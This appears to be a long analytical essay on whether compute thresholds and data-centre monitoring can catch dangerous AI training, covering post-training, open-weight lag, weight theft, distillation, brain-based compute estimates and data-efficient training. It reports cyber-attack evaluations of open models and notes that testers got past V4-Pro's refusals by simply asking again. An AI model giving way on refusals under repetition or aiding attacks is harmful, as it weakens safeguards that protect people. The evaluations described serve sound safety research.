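OpenAI has already made a better model without a larger training run, and no legal cap forced it to. GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that it used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Colossus 1 could have done that much computation in about ten days.

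### More training after pre-training

The saving came from post-training, which is the training a model gets after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, one kind of post-training, a model attempts many problems, such as mathematical questions or programming tasks. A program checks the results, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make models reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning. Until then, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new techniques, tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training.

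Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, OpenAI could use the new techniques to match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not have time. Experiments on a larger model are slower and take more compute, good practice problems take time to write, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

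Reasoning models also use more compute at inference, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that is about 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer with 30,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much compute as a plain answer of 300 tokens, but an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak could still do the work in under ten seconds. Inference adds up only over a great many answers. Training takes 6ND operations and running the model on T tokens takes 2NT, so the two are equal when

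T = 3D

For V4-Pro this means 99 trillion tokens. A single user will never come near that number, but a company with millions of customers might.

### What is known about 2026

Epoch AI expected the move to smaller training runs to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, the total grows by only 9 per cent in the first four months. After eight months, reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training, and the total has doubled. After a year, the total is eleven times its starting level. Developers therefore can't keep scaling up reasoning training at this rate for much more than a year before they need very large runs again, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

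It is hard for outsiders to check whether the balance has shifted back. Epoch AI's table of models from May 2026 has no training compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no public measurement shows how their developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies keep improving models after release through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or more computation per answer. This suggests that post-training still matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much compute post-training takes.

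### Single runs and total compute

A regulator who judges models by the size of their training runs may miss capable ones. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, but scored 147 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, so the three models may be equally capable. On these estimates, only Grok 4 exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, and Kimi K2.5 is below even the EU's threshold.

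OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its main model probably shrank. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The company needs large data centres for these experiments and for its users, whatever the size of its final run. Satellite surveys can therefore still find the data centres that leading developers use, even if a compute threshold for single training runs misses their best model.

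This argument is good for companies at the frontier but weaker for their followers, who don't have to repeat every failed experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a model from a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but came close to matching its performance within seven months. The team trained RoseTTAFold on 64 chips for four weeks, and it scored 80 per cent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Followers still have to do some research of their own, though. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

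Large data centres and modest training runs can also create a hardware overhang, meaning more chips than existing methods can turn into capability. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly. A developer that learns to do post-training on a much larger scale could therefore start a much larger run immediately, without changing how the site looks from above.

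### Running a model that somebody else trained

Barnett points out that a few chips are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the largest open models, which take up a terabyte. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the servers draw 24 kilowatts, about 1/400 of the power used by the smallest site that a satellite survey can reliably find.

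For anyone who has a model's parameters (its weights), C_needed is zero because the training is already done. The cost of the original run then protects nobody, whether the developer published the weights or a thief copied them. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors. If only a small group had the weights, authorities might stop further spread but could hardly verify that no other copies existed. Theft is hard to rule out because developers normally keep many copies during training, on different chips and from different stages of the run. A developer could also secretly copy the weights out of hardware meant to keep them secure.

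Chips still limit how much someone can do with a stolen model. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, only large sites may be able to run it at that scale, and governments could monitor those sites.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models have consistently been somewhat behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind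 are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Even an eight-month delay is shorter than the one to four years that a hundredfold safety margin would last at the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. The one-to-four-year range is for a group that must train its own model with little compute. With open weights, a company with thousands of chips trains the model and releases it to everyone.

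In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined two Chinese models, V4-Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model even at its release, so V4-Pro was further behind on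 this test than the headline range suggests. The institute gives the network test less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so a real company could be harder to attack.

An attempt on the network that used the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At 10^11 FLOP per token, such an attempt took V4-Pro about 10^19 FLOP, or a millionth of its training compute. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

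AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, so the results don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology. They also don't show whether such models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

Later measurements do not show the gap closing. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On general benchmarks, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

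A model half a year behind the best closed models can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. But the delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare.

The delay also depends on companies choosing to publish their models. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, and Meta has wavered about publishing. A government that wanted to lengthen the delay could therefore try to influence that decision, which is easier than controlling copies afterwards.

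### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, others can distil the model by training their own on its answers. In 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

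| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

One pass through the examples takes 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter student, by the formula C = 6ND. One H100 could do that in ten days. Alibaba used an estimated 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 5,000 times as much, to train the model that became the student, and DeepSeek about 4 × 10^24 to train R1. Someone who starts with both models doesn't have to repeat either training run.

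The scores overstate what the student model has learned, because they cover only mathematics and science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The compute gap between companies is larger than that. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To build a model that reasons well in many kinds of task, a developer probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

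Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If we assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, 10 million exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its student models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

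A compute threshold does little about distillation, because regulators cannot independently check whether a developer used it to stay below the threshold, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The company that runs the teacher model can do more by blocking suspicious customers and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that such measures, together with tighter rules on renting chips, could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. None of these measures work for a teacher model with open weights, such as R1, because anyone can run it on their own chips and collect as many answers as they like.

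## The human brain as evidence of how little training could suffice

Distillation and open weights save a follower compute only because another developer has already done a large training run. The human brain suggests that large runs may not be necessary. A newborn can become a competent engineer or virologist within about thirty years, using a brain that consumes about 20 watts. If a computer could learn as efficiently, the training compute for a dangerous capability might be small enough to hide. How small depends on how much computation a brain performs, which researchers can only estimate roughly.

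### From synapses to 10^24 FLOP

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The signals pass through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much a spike affects the next neuron, and learning changes these strengths. Synapses therefore resemble the parameters of an artificial neural network.

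Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, if it had the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast AI progress, and consulted more than 30 experts. The method he relies on most counts spikes:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

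The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what each spike does, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. His central estimate is 10^15, about the peak speed of one H100, and he thinks it more likely than not that this would be enough.

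Physics sets a much looser limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy use limits how much computation it can do. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith sees less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second to match the brain. He also made estimates by scaling up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, such as recognising images, but he trusts these less because nobody is sure what else the relevant parts of the brain do.

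Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second reaches a total of

C = 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

by the age of thirty. Other assumptions about the brain's speed change the total in proportion.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Thirty years of learning | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second (Carlsmith's low figures) | 10^22 FLOP | 3 |
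| 10^15 (his central estimate) | 10^24 | 290 |
| 10^17 (his high figures) | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 10^21 (the limit from physics) | 10^30 | 290 million |

A training run at the central figure would be small by current standards. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times as much, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, 500 times as much. Even Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took 1.7 times as much. A satellite survey would almost certainly miss 290 chips, and the run would be just within the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

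To finish training in 100 days, the program would have to learn 110 times faster than a person does. It would have to run at 110 times the speed of a brain, or many copies would have to learn different things at once and then combine what they had learned. Developers train today's neural networks on many examples at once, but nobody knows whether a brain-like method would allow this. If it didn't, training would take longer but need fewer chips, and three H100s could be enough to learn as fast as a child does.

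### Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did not know how much training compute this would take, so she derived several estimates from biology and weighted each by her confidence in it. Epoch AI's summary of her draft report lists the median and weight of each estimate.

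| Anchor | Assumption | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns with roughly the computation a brain performs while growing up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | A model with the brain's processing power needs as much data as scaling laws for neural networks predict | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| Genome | A model with the brain's processing power has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
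| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all these figures are far too low.

Cotra's lifetime median is 10,000 times the product of brain speed and time. She raised it because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game StarCraft, had already used enough compute for transformative AI.

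The comparison with other machines is a weak reason to raise the estimate, since Carlsmith's figure already describes what a computer would need rather than what neurons do. AlphaStar is better evidence, but only about the methods of the time. Cotra was estimating what training would take with 2020 methods, so it made sense for her to raise the figure. The unadjusted 10^24 is more relevant to how little compute some future method might need.

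The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that on average each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If each performed 10^4 FLOP per second, together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years).

The evolution figure of 10^41 is 10^17 times the computation of a single human lifetime. A factor of 10^10 comes from counting a whole world of animals instead of one brain, and a factor of 10^7 from counting 300 million years instead of thirty. The lifetime figure covers what a brain learns with the design it was born with, while the evolution figure covers the search that produced the design. Evolution searched wastefully, by making random changes and keeping those that left more descendants. Engineers can work out why a design fails, so they should need far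 less computation. However, the evolution figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

Comparing the lifetime anchor with the neural-network anchors suggests how much protection inefficient learning provides. Cotra expected a transformative model to use about 10^16 FLOP to process what a person takes in each second. The lowest neural-network median, 10^32 FLOP, would therefore cover 10^16 seconds of experience, or about 300 million years, which is ten million times as long as a person needs. The extra data accounts for nearly all of the difference between the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP and 10^32 FLOP.

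Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, considers this about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent (a tripling), which is at the low end of current estimates. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. The choice of anchor mattered much less, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out.

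### Byrnes's case for a gaming computer

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, is more than enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, uses AGI to mean a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He was 75 per cent confident that a gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, could run such a system at human speed, assuming researchers had already had a few years to make the method efficient.

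Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula but chooses lower numbers. He prefers 10^14 synapses because the higher figure came from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded several quantities up. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1. He also thinks 1 FLOP per spike is enough, partly because one plausible model of what happens at synapses needs little more than simple logical operations.

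Byrnes then argues that a program need not imitate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfect imitation of it struggled on a 3-gigahertz computer, but good enough imitations had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's method could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100 compared with simulating neurons, though he says he has not justified this number.

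Byrnes's 75 per cent figure applies to running an AGI. His claim about training also assumes that AGI would need about as little computation for training, relative to running, as humans do. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million. He concludes that if the human ratio applied to AGI and a gaming computer could run it, people could also train it from scratch on hardware that nobody can trace.

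Thirty years of brain computation at 10^14 FLOP per second comes to 10^23 FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 graphics card would need 38 years to perform at its peak speed. A hundred cards at 40 per cent of their peak would take almost a year. If Byrnes's unproven factor of 100 were right, one card at 40 per cent of its peak could do it in about a year.

When Byrnes published his argument about memory, he estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its storage capacity. A learner may need much more capacity than it seems to use, because it has to keep track of many unlikely ideas until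 evidence favours one of them.

Byrnes kept his 75 per cent estimate, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes do not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He may be right that any one thought uses only a small part of what a person knows, in which case most of that knowledge could stay in slower storage. Even so, the corrections make a single card look less plausible than it did in 2023.

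Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes discusses, thinks the brain's wiring is poorly suited to a graphics card. The card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers, but most pairs of neurons aren't connected, so a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates the card would need about 10^17 FLOP per second to make up for the wasted operations. He also thinks reading 10^14 synapses from memory fast enough would take 100 cards. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 does a comparable amount of language processing with no more computation than the brain uses, so the brain's many synapses do not seem to save it any work.

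This disagreement hardly affects whether an outsider could detect AGI training, though it does affect whether a hobbyist could do it at home. Cannell's own estimate is that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards. Even if each needed as much power as an H100, they would draw 1.5 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite surveys become reliable.

### What kind of limit the brain sets

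The brain proves that at least one learner can reach adult human competence with the computation it performs in thirty years. The least that any possible learner needs cannot be more than that:

C_min ≤ C_brain ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The inequality holds for a learner that starts with what a newborn has. The number on the right is an estimate that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The human brain shows that human-level competence does not inherently require enormous training runs, but we cannot infer from it how much compute the first dangerous system will take. Developers have to use the methods they know, and they may reach a dangerous capability through enormous runs long before anyone learns to match the brain's efficiency. Governments that monitor large data centres could then see those runs.

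A dangerous system could also need much less than 10^24 FLOP, because many skills require only a fraction of a human mind. Byrnes repeats the AI researcher Paul Christiano's observation that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes puts such a chess program at under 50 million parameters and a honey bee's brain at about a billion synapses. AlphaFold's first version took about 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the lifetime figure.

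Even for general competence, humans are probably not the most efficient learners possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) notes that humans spend little of their lives on focused study and that evolution was limited by biological constraints. It cites an estimate that better data and algorithms could make training 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning. Forethought presents the paper as a rough research note, and no existing system is evidence for these gains in the way the brain is evidence for the 10^24 figure.

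One competent person usually doesn't cause a catastrophe, and the world already has many virologists. But the owner of a trained model can copy it. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the 290 chips used to train a human-level system in 100 days could then run more than a hundred copies of it at human speed.

A training method as efficient as the brain would need at most 10 times the 10^23 FLOP that a group could use undisturbed, so the safety margin would be at most a factor of 10. If Byrnes's lower estimate of the brain's speed is right, the group would already have enough computing power.

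### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain already has a structure, learning rules and drives that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure leaves out that process. A critic can therefore argue that human training took closer to 10^41 FLOP, and that childhood is only the last stage, like fine-tuning an already trained model.

The size of the genome makes that comparison hard to sustain. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or less than 0.8 gigabytes in total. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, over a thousand times as much. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have at most one bit for every 16,000 synapses. It therefore cannot contain the strengths of the connections in an adult's brain and can only describe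 how to build a brain that learns them.

A short description can still take a lot of computation to find, just as a short password can take a long time to guess. Cotra's genome anchor allows for this. It assumes a model with fewer than a billion parameters, but its median estimate of training compute is still 10^33 FLOP, because each piece of feedback on whether a change helped could take years of simulated experience.

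The objection therefore holds for finding a method, but not for using one. A developer may spend far more than 10^24 FLOP on experiments to discover how to make an AI learn like a brain. Once the method is known, others can train with it without repeating those experiments.

Researchers disagree about how hard the search will be. Some think evolution filled the brain with so much finely adjusted machinery that programmers will take a long time to match it. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), offers some support for Byrnes's view. Human brains look like enlarged primate brains, and geneticists have not found major new mutations that would explain human intelligence. This suggests that humans did not need their own brain design, but the design all primates share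 may still be intricate.

### What the senses contribute

People usually compare children with language models by the number of words each learns from, but children also see, hear and touch things all day. If the senses supply as much data as a large training set, people may not be very efficient learners after all.

This objection concerns data efficiency and does not change the estimate of compute. The 10^24 FLOP cover everything the brain does in thirty years, including seeing and hearing. If a machine needed video as well as text to learn in the same way, its developer would have to collect the video, but the training run would need no more compute.

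The senses also provide less information than the objection implies. As Gwern points out, most of what a person sees is predictable from what came just before, and estimates of the useful content of an image are usually a few hundred or a thousand tokens. A person who took in 1,000 tokens every waking second for thirty years, at 16 waking hours a day, would receive about 630 billion tokens. That is a fiftieth of V4-Pro's training text, and most of those tokens would repeat the previous second.

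Gwern adds that people who are deaf or blind often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That would not be possible if intelligence depended on the volume of data from the eyes or ears. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but nobody grows up without any senses, and even a blind child can explore a room and ask questions. Choosing what to learn next in this way may greatly reduce the data a child needs. Gwern doubts that such choices explain the whole gap, because children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

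### Whether a count of FLOP can describe a brain

Neurons don't perform arithmetic on numbers, and neuroscientists don't know which properties of neurons matter for thinking. Besides spikes, cells in the brain communicate through gases, hormone-like chemicals and direct electrical contact. Non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, may also take part. If much of this is essential to thinking, the estimate of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is too low.

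The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, but the methods failed to explain how it processed information.

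Carlsmith replies that he is estimating how many FLOP would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any means, so neurons don't have to work like computers. The estimate would be too low if it left out something essential, and too high if it included simulating detail that doesn't affect the brain's performance. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but admits that his choice of experts may have favoured them.

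Some comparisons with existing models also suggest that the estimate is not wildly wrong. Cannell calculates that the language areas of the brain perform 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime, while GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 to train. The brain also learns from hundreds of times less text, which he explains by treating it as equivalent to a much larger model. But this is only a check on plausibility, because the calculation already assumes a brain speed close to Byrnes's figure, and GPT-3 and a person do not have the same command of language.

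A count of operations also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which Carlsmith assumes are good enough to keep the processors busy. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had the computer regenerate them at every step. A developer who had to store every synapse might need far more chips than the 290 that the operations alone require.

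### The missing algorithm

Nobody knows how to write a program that learns the way a brain does. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that his figures do not imply that such systems will come soon.

The record so far supports him. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the lifetime figure. If compute were all that was missing, PaLM should have been able to learn whatever a person can. Companies have since trained many models with more compute, and none of them learns a new profession from as little material as a person does.

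Gwern gives a reason to expect this will not change quickly. In 1949, Donald Hebb published the first learning rule that real neurons could follow. Scientists have proposed many others since, but none has worked better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to correct a neural network's parameters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds that no new approach had displaced the existing one by 2026.

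Past failures are only weak evidence about a discovery that would need to happen just once. Byrnes expects somebody to find a far more efficient method, and expects the effects to be sudden. If 10^24 FLOP is about right, a group with 290 chips currently cannot achieve human-like learning because it does not know the method. Inspectors cannot measure knowledge of the method, and governments cannot ration it as they can chips.

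## Language models trained on as little text as a child hears

Some researchers are looking for more efficient learning methods by training models on only as much text as a child hears. They usually report how much data a method saves, but an inspector needs to know how much compute it saves.

Suppose a new method needs s times less text than an ordinary single-pass training run, but makes e passes through it with a model that has n times as many parameters. The formula C = 6ND then gives

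C_new / C_old = n × e / s

If a method needs only a tenth of the text, training a model of the same size with one pass through that text takes a tenth of the compute. Ten passes take as much compute as one pass through the full text, and a hundred passes take ten times as much.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual contest for models trained on small amounts of text. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The higher limit is a little more than the highest estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* of how many words a child hears by the age of twelve. The organisers want better training methods, and models that researchers can use to study how children learn language. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), this year's contest also has a multilingual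 track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

According to *Once Upon a Time* (2025), that year's scoring used nine tests without fine-tuning and seven tasks that required it. Some of the nine tests use pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

GPT-BERT won both main tracks in 2024, against 18 entries in one and 32 in the other, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). It is trained both to predict the next word, as GPT models are, and to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track also fills in hidden words, and changes how it chooses them during training, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Hiding words probably helps because a model can practise on the same sentence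 many times with different gaps.

A separate Chinese contest had its first round in 2026, with 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) names BabyDragon-v4 as the overall winner. The model has 104 million parameters and was trained to fill in hidden words and predict how Chinese characters are pronounced. It went through its training text 60 times. If that text was about 100 million tokens long, training took 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 60 times as much as a single pass would take but still little enough for one H100 to perform in under three hours.

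BabyLM's rules now limit most leaderboard entries to about ten passes over the training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for this year's contest, says that entries with more compute tended to score higher in 2024. The organisers disliked this because children do not hear the same input over and over, and because many participants cannot afford long training runs. They did not limit compute itself, since counting FLOP is harder than counting words and might put people off. So an entrant can still improve a score by training a larger model on the same words.

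Results from the BabyLM challenge show that a model can learn much of a language's grammar from about as much text as a child hears. They are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a model can pass most of the challenge's tests without being able to write a program or explain a laboratory method.

### Using compute to make up for missing text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. They expect this to become common because each year the amount of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold.

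The main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. The researchers first made more passes over the text and trained larger models, as developers normally do when text runs short. Both helped for a while and then made the models worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means memorising accidental details of the training text that do not occur elsewhere.

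Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. For the largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. The prediction error L then fell steadily as the number of parameters N, in billions, increased:

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have an error of 3.43. The best model without the stronger weight decay had an error of 3.75.

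Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different text order, and averaged their predictions. According to a theory they cite, text contains many useful patterns, and a single network tends to learn only one when any of several would work. Separately trained networks learn different ones, so an ensemble uses more of them. The ensembles worked best when each model made twice as many passes over the text as is best for a single model, with half the weight decay. These settings somewhat overfitted each model, but the models overfitted in different ways.

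The researchers estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would have an error of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the saving persists with more text, though the researchers expect these estimates to be noisy.

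The ensemble's compute can be estimated from the researchers' rule for the number of passes, which gives 16 for models of this size:

C = 5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8) × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100 could train the ensemble in four days. But the ensemble took about 11,000 times as much compute as training a single model with 10 million parameters on the 200 million tokens once, which is what a developer who wanted to save compute would do under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With unlimited text, a developer could have used the ensemble's compute to train a single model with 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and would presumably have got a better model. The method therefore makes sense only for a developer with plenty of chips and too little text.

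Distillation reduces the computing power needed to run the finished model. The researchers trained a single model with 300 million parameters partly on text that an ensemble of eight such models had written, and the single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. Training still takes at least as much computing power as before, because the developer must train all eight models first.

One of the experiments may have saved both data and compute. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta, on mathematical text. Four models trained on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.4 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2. The four models together process 16 billion tokens per pass, so up to four passes would take less compute than one pass through the full text.

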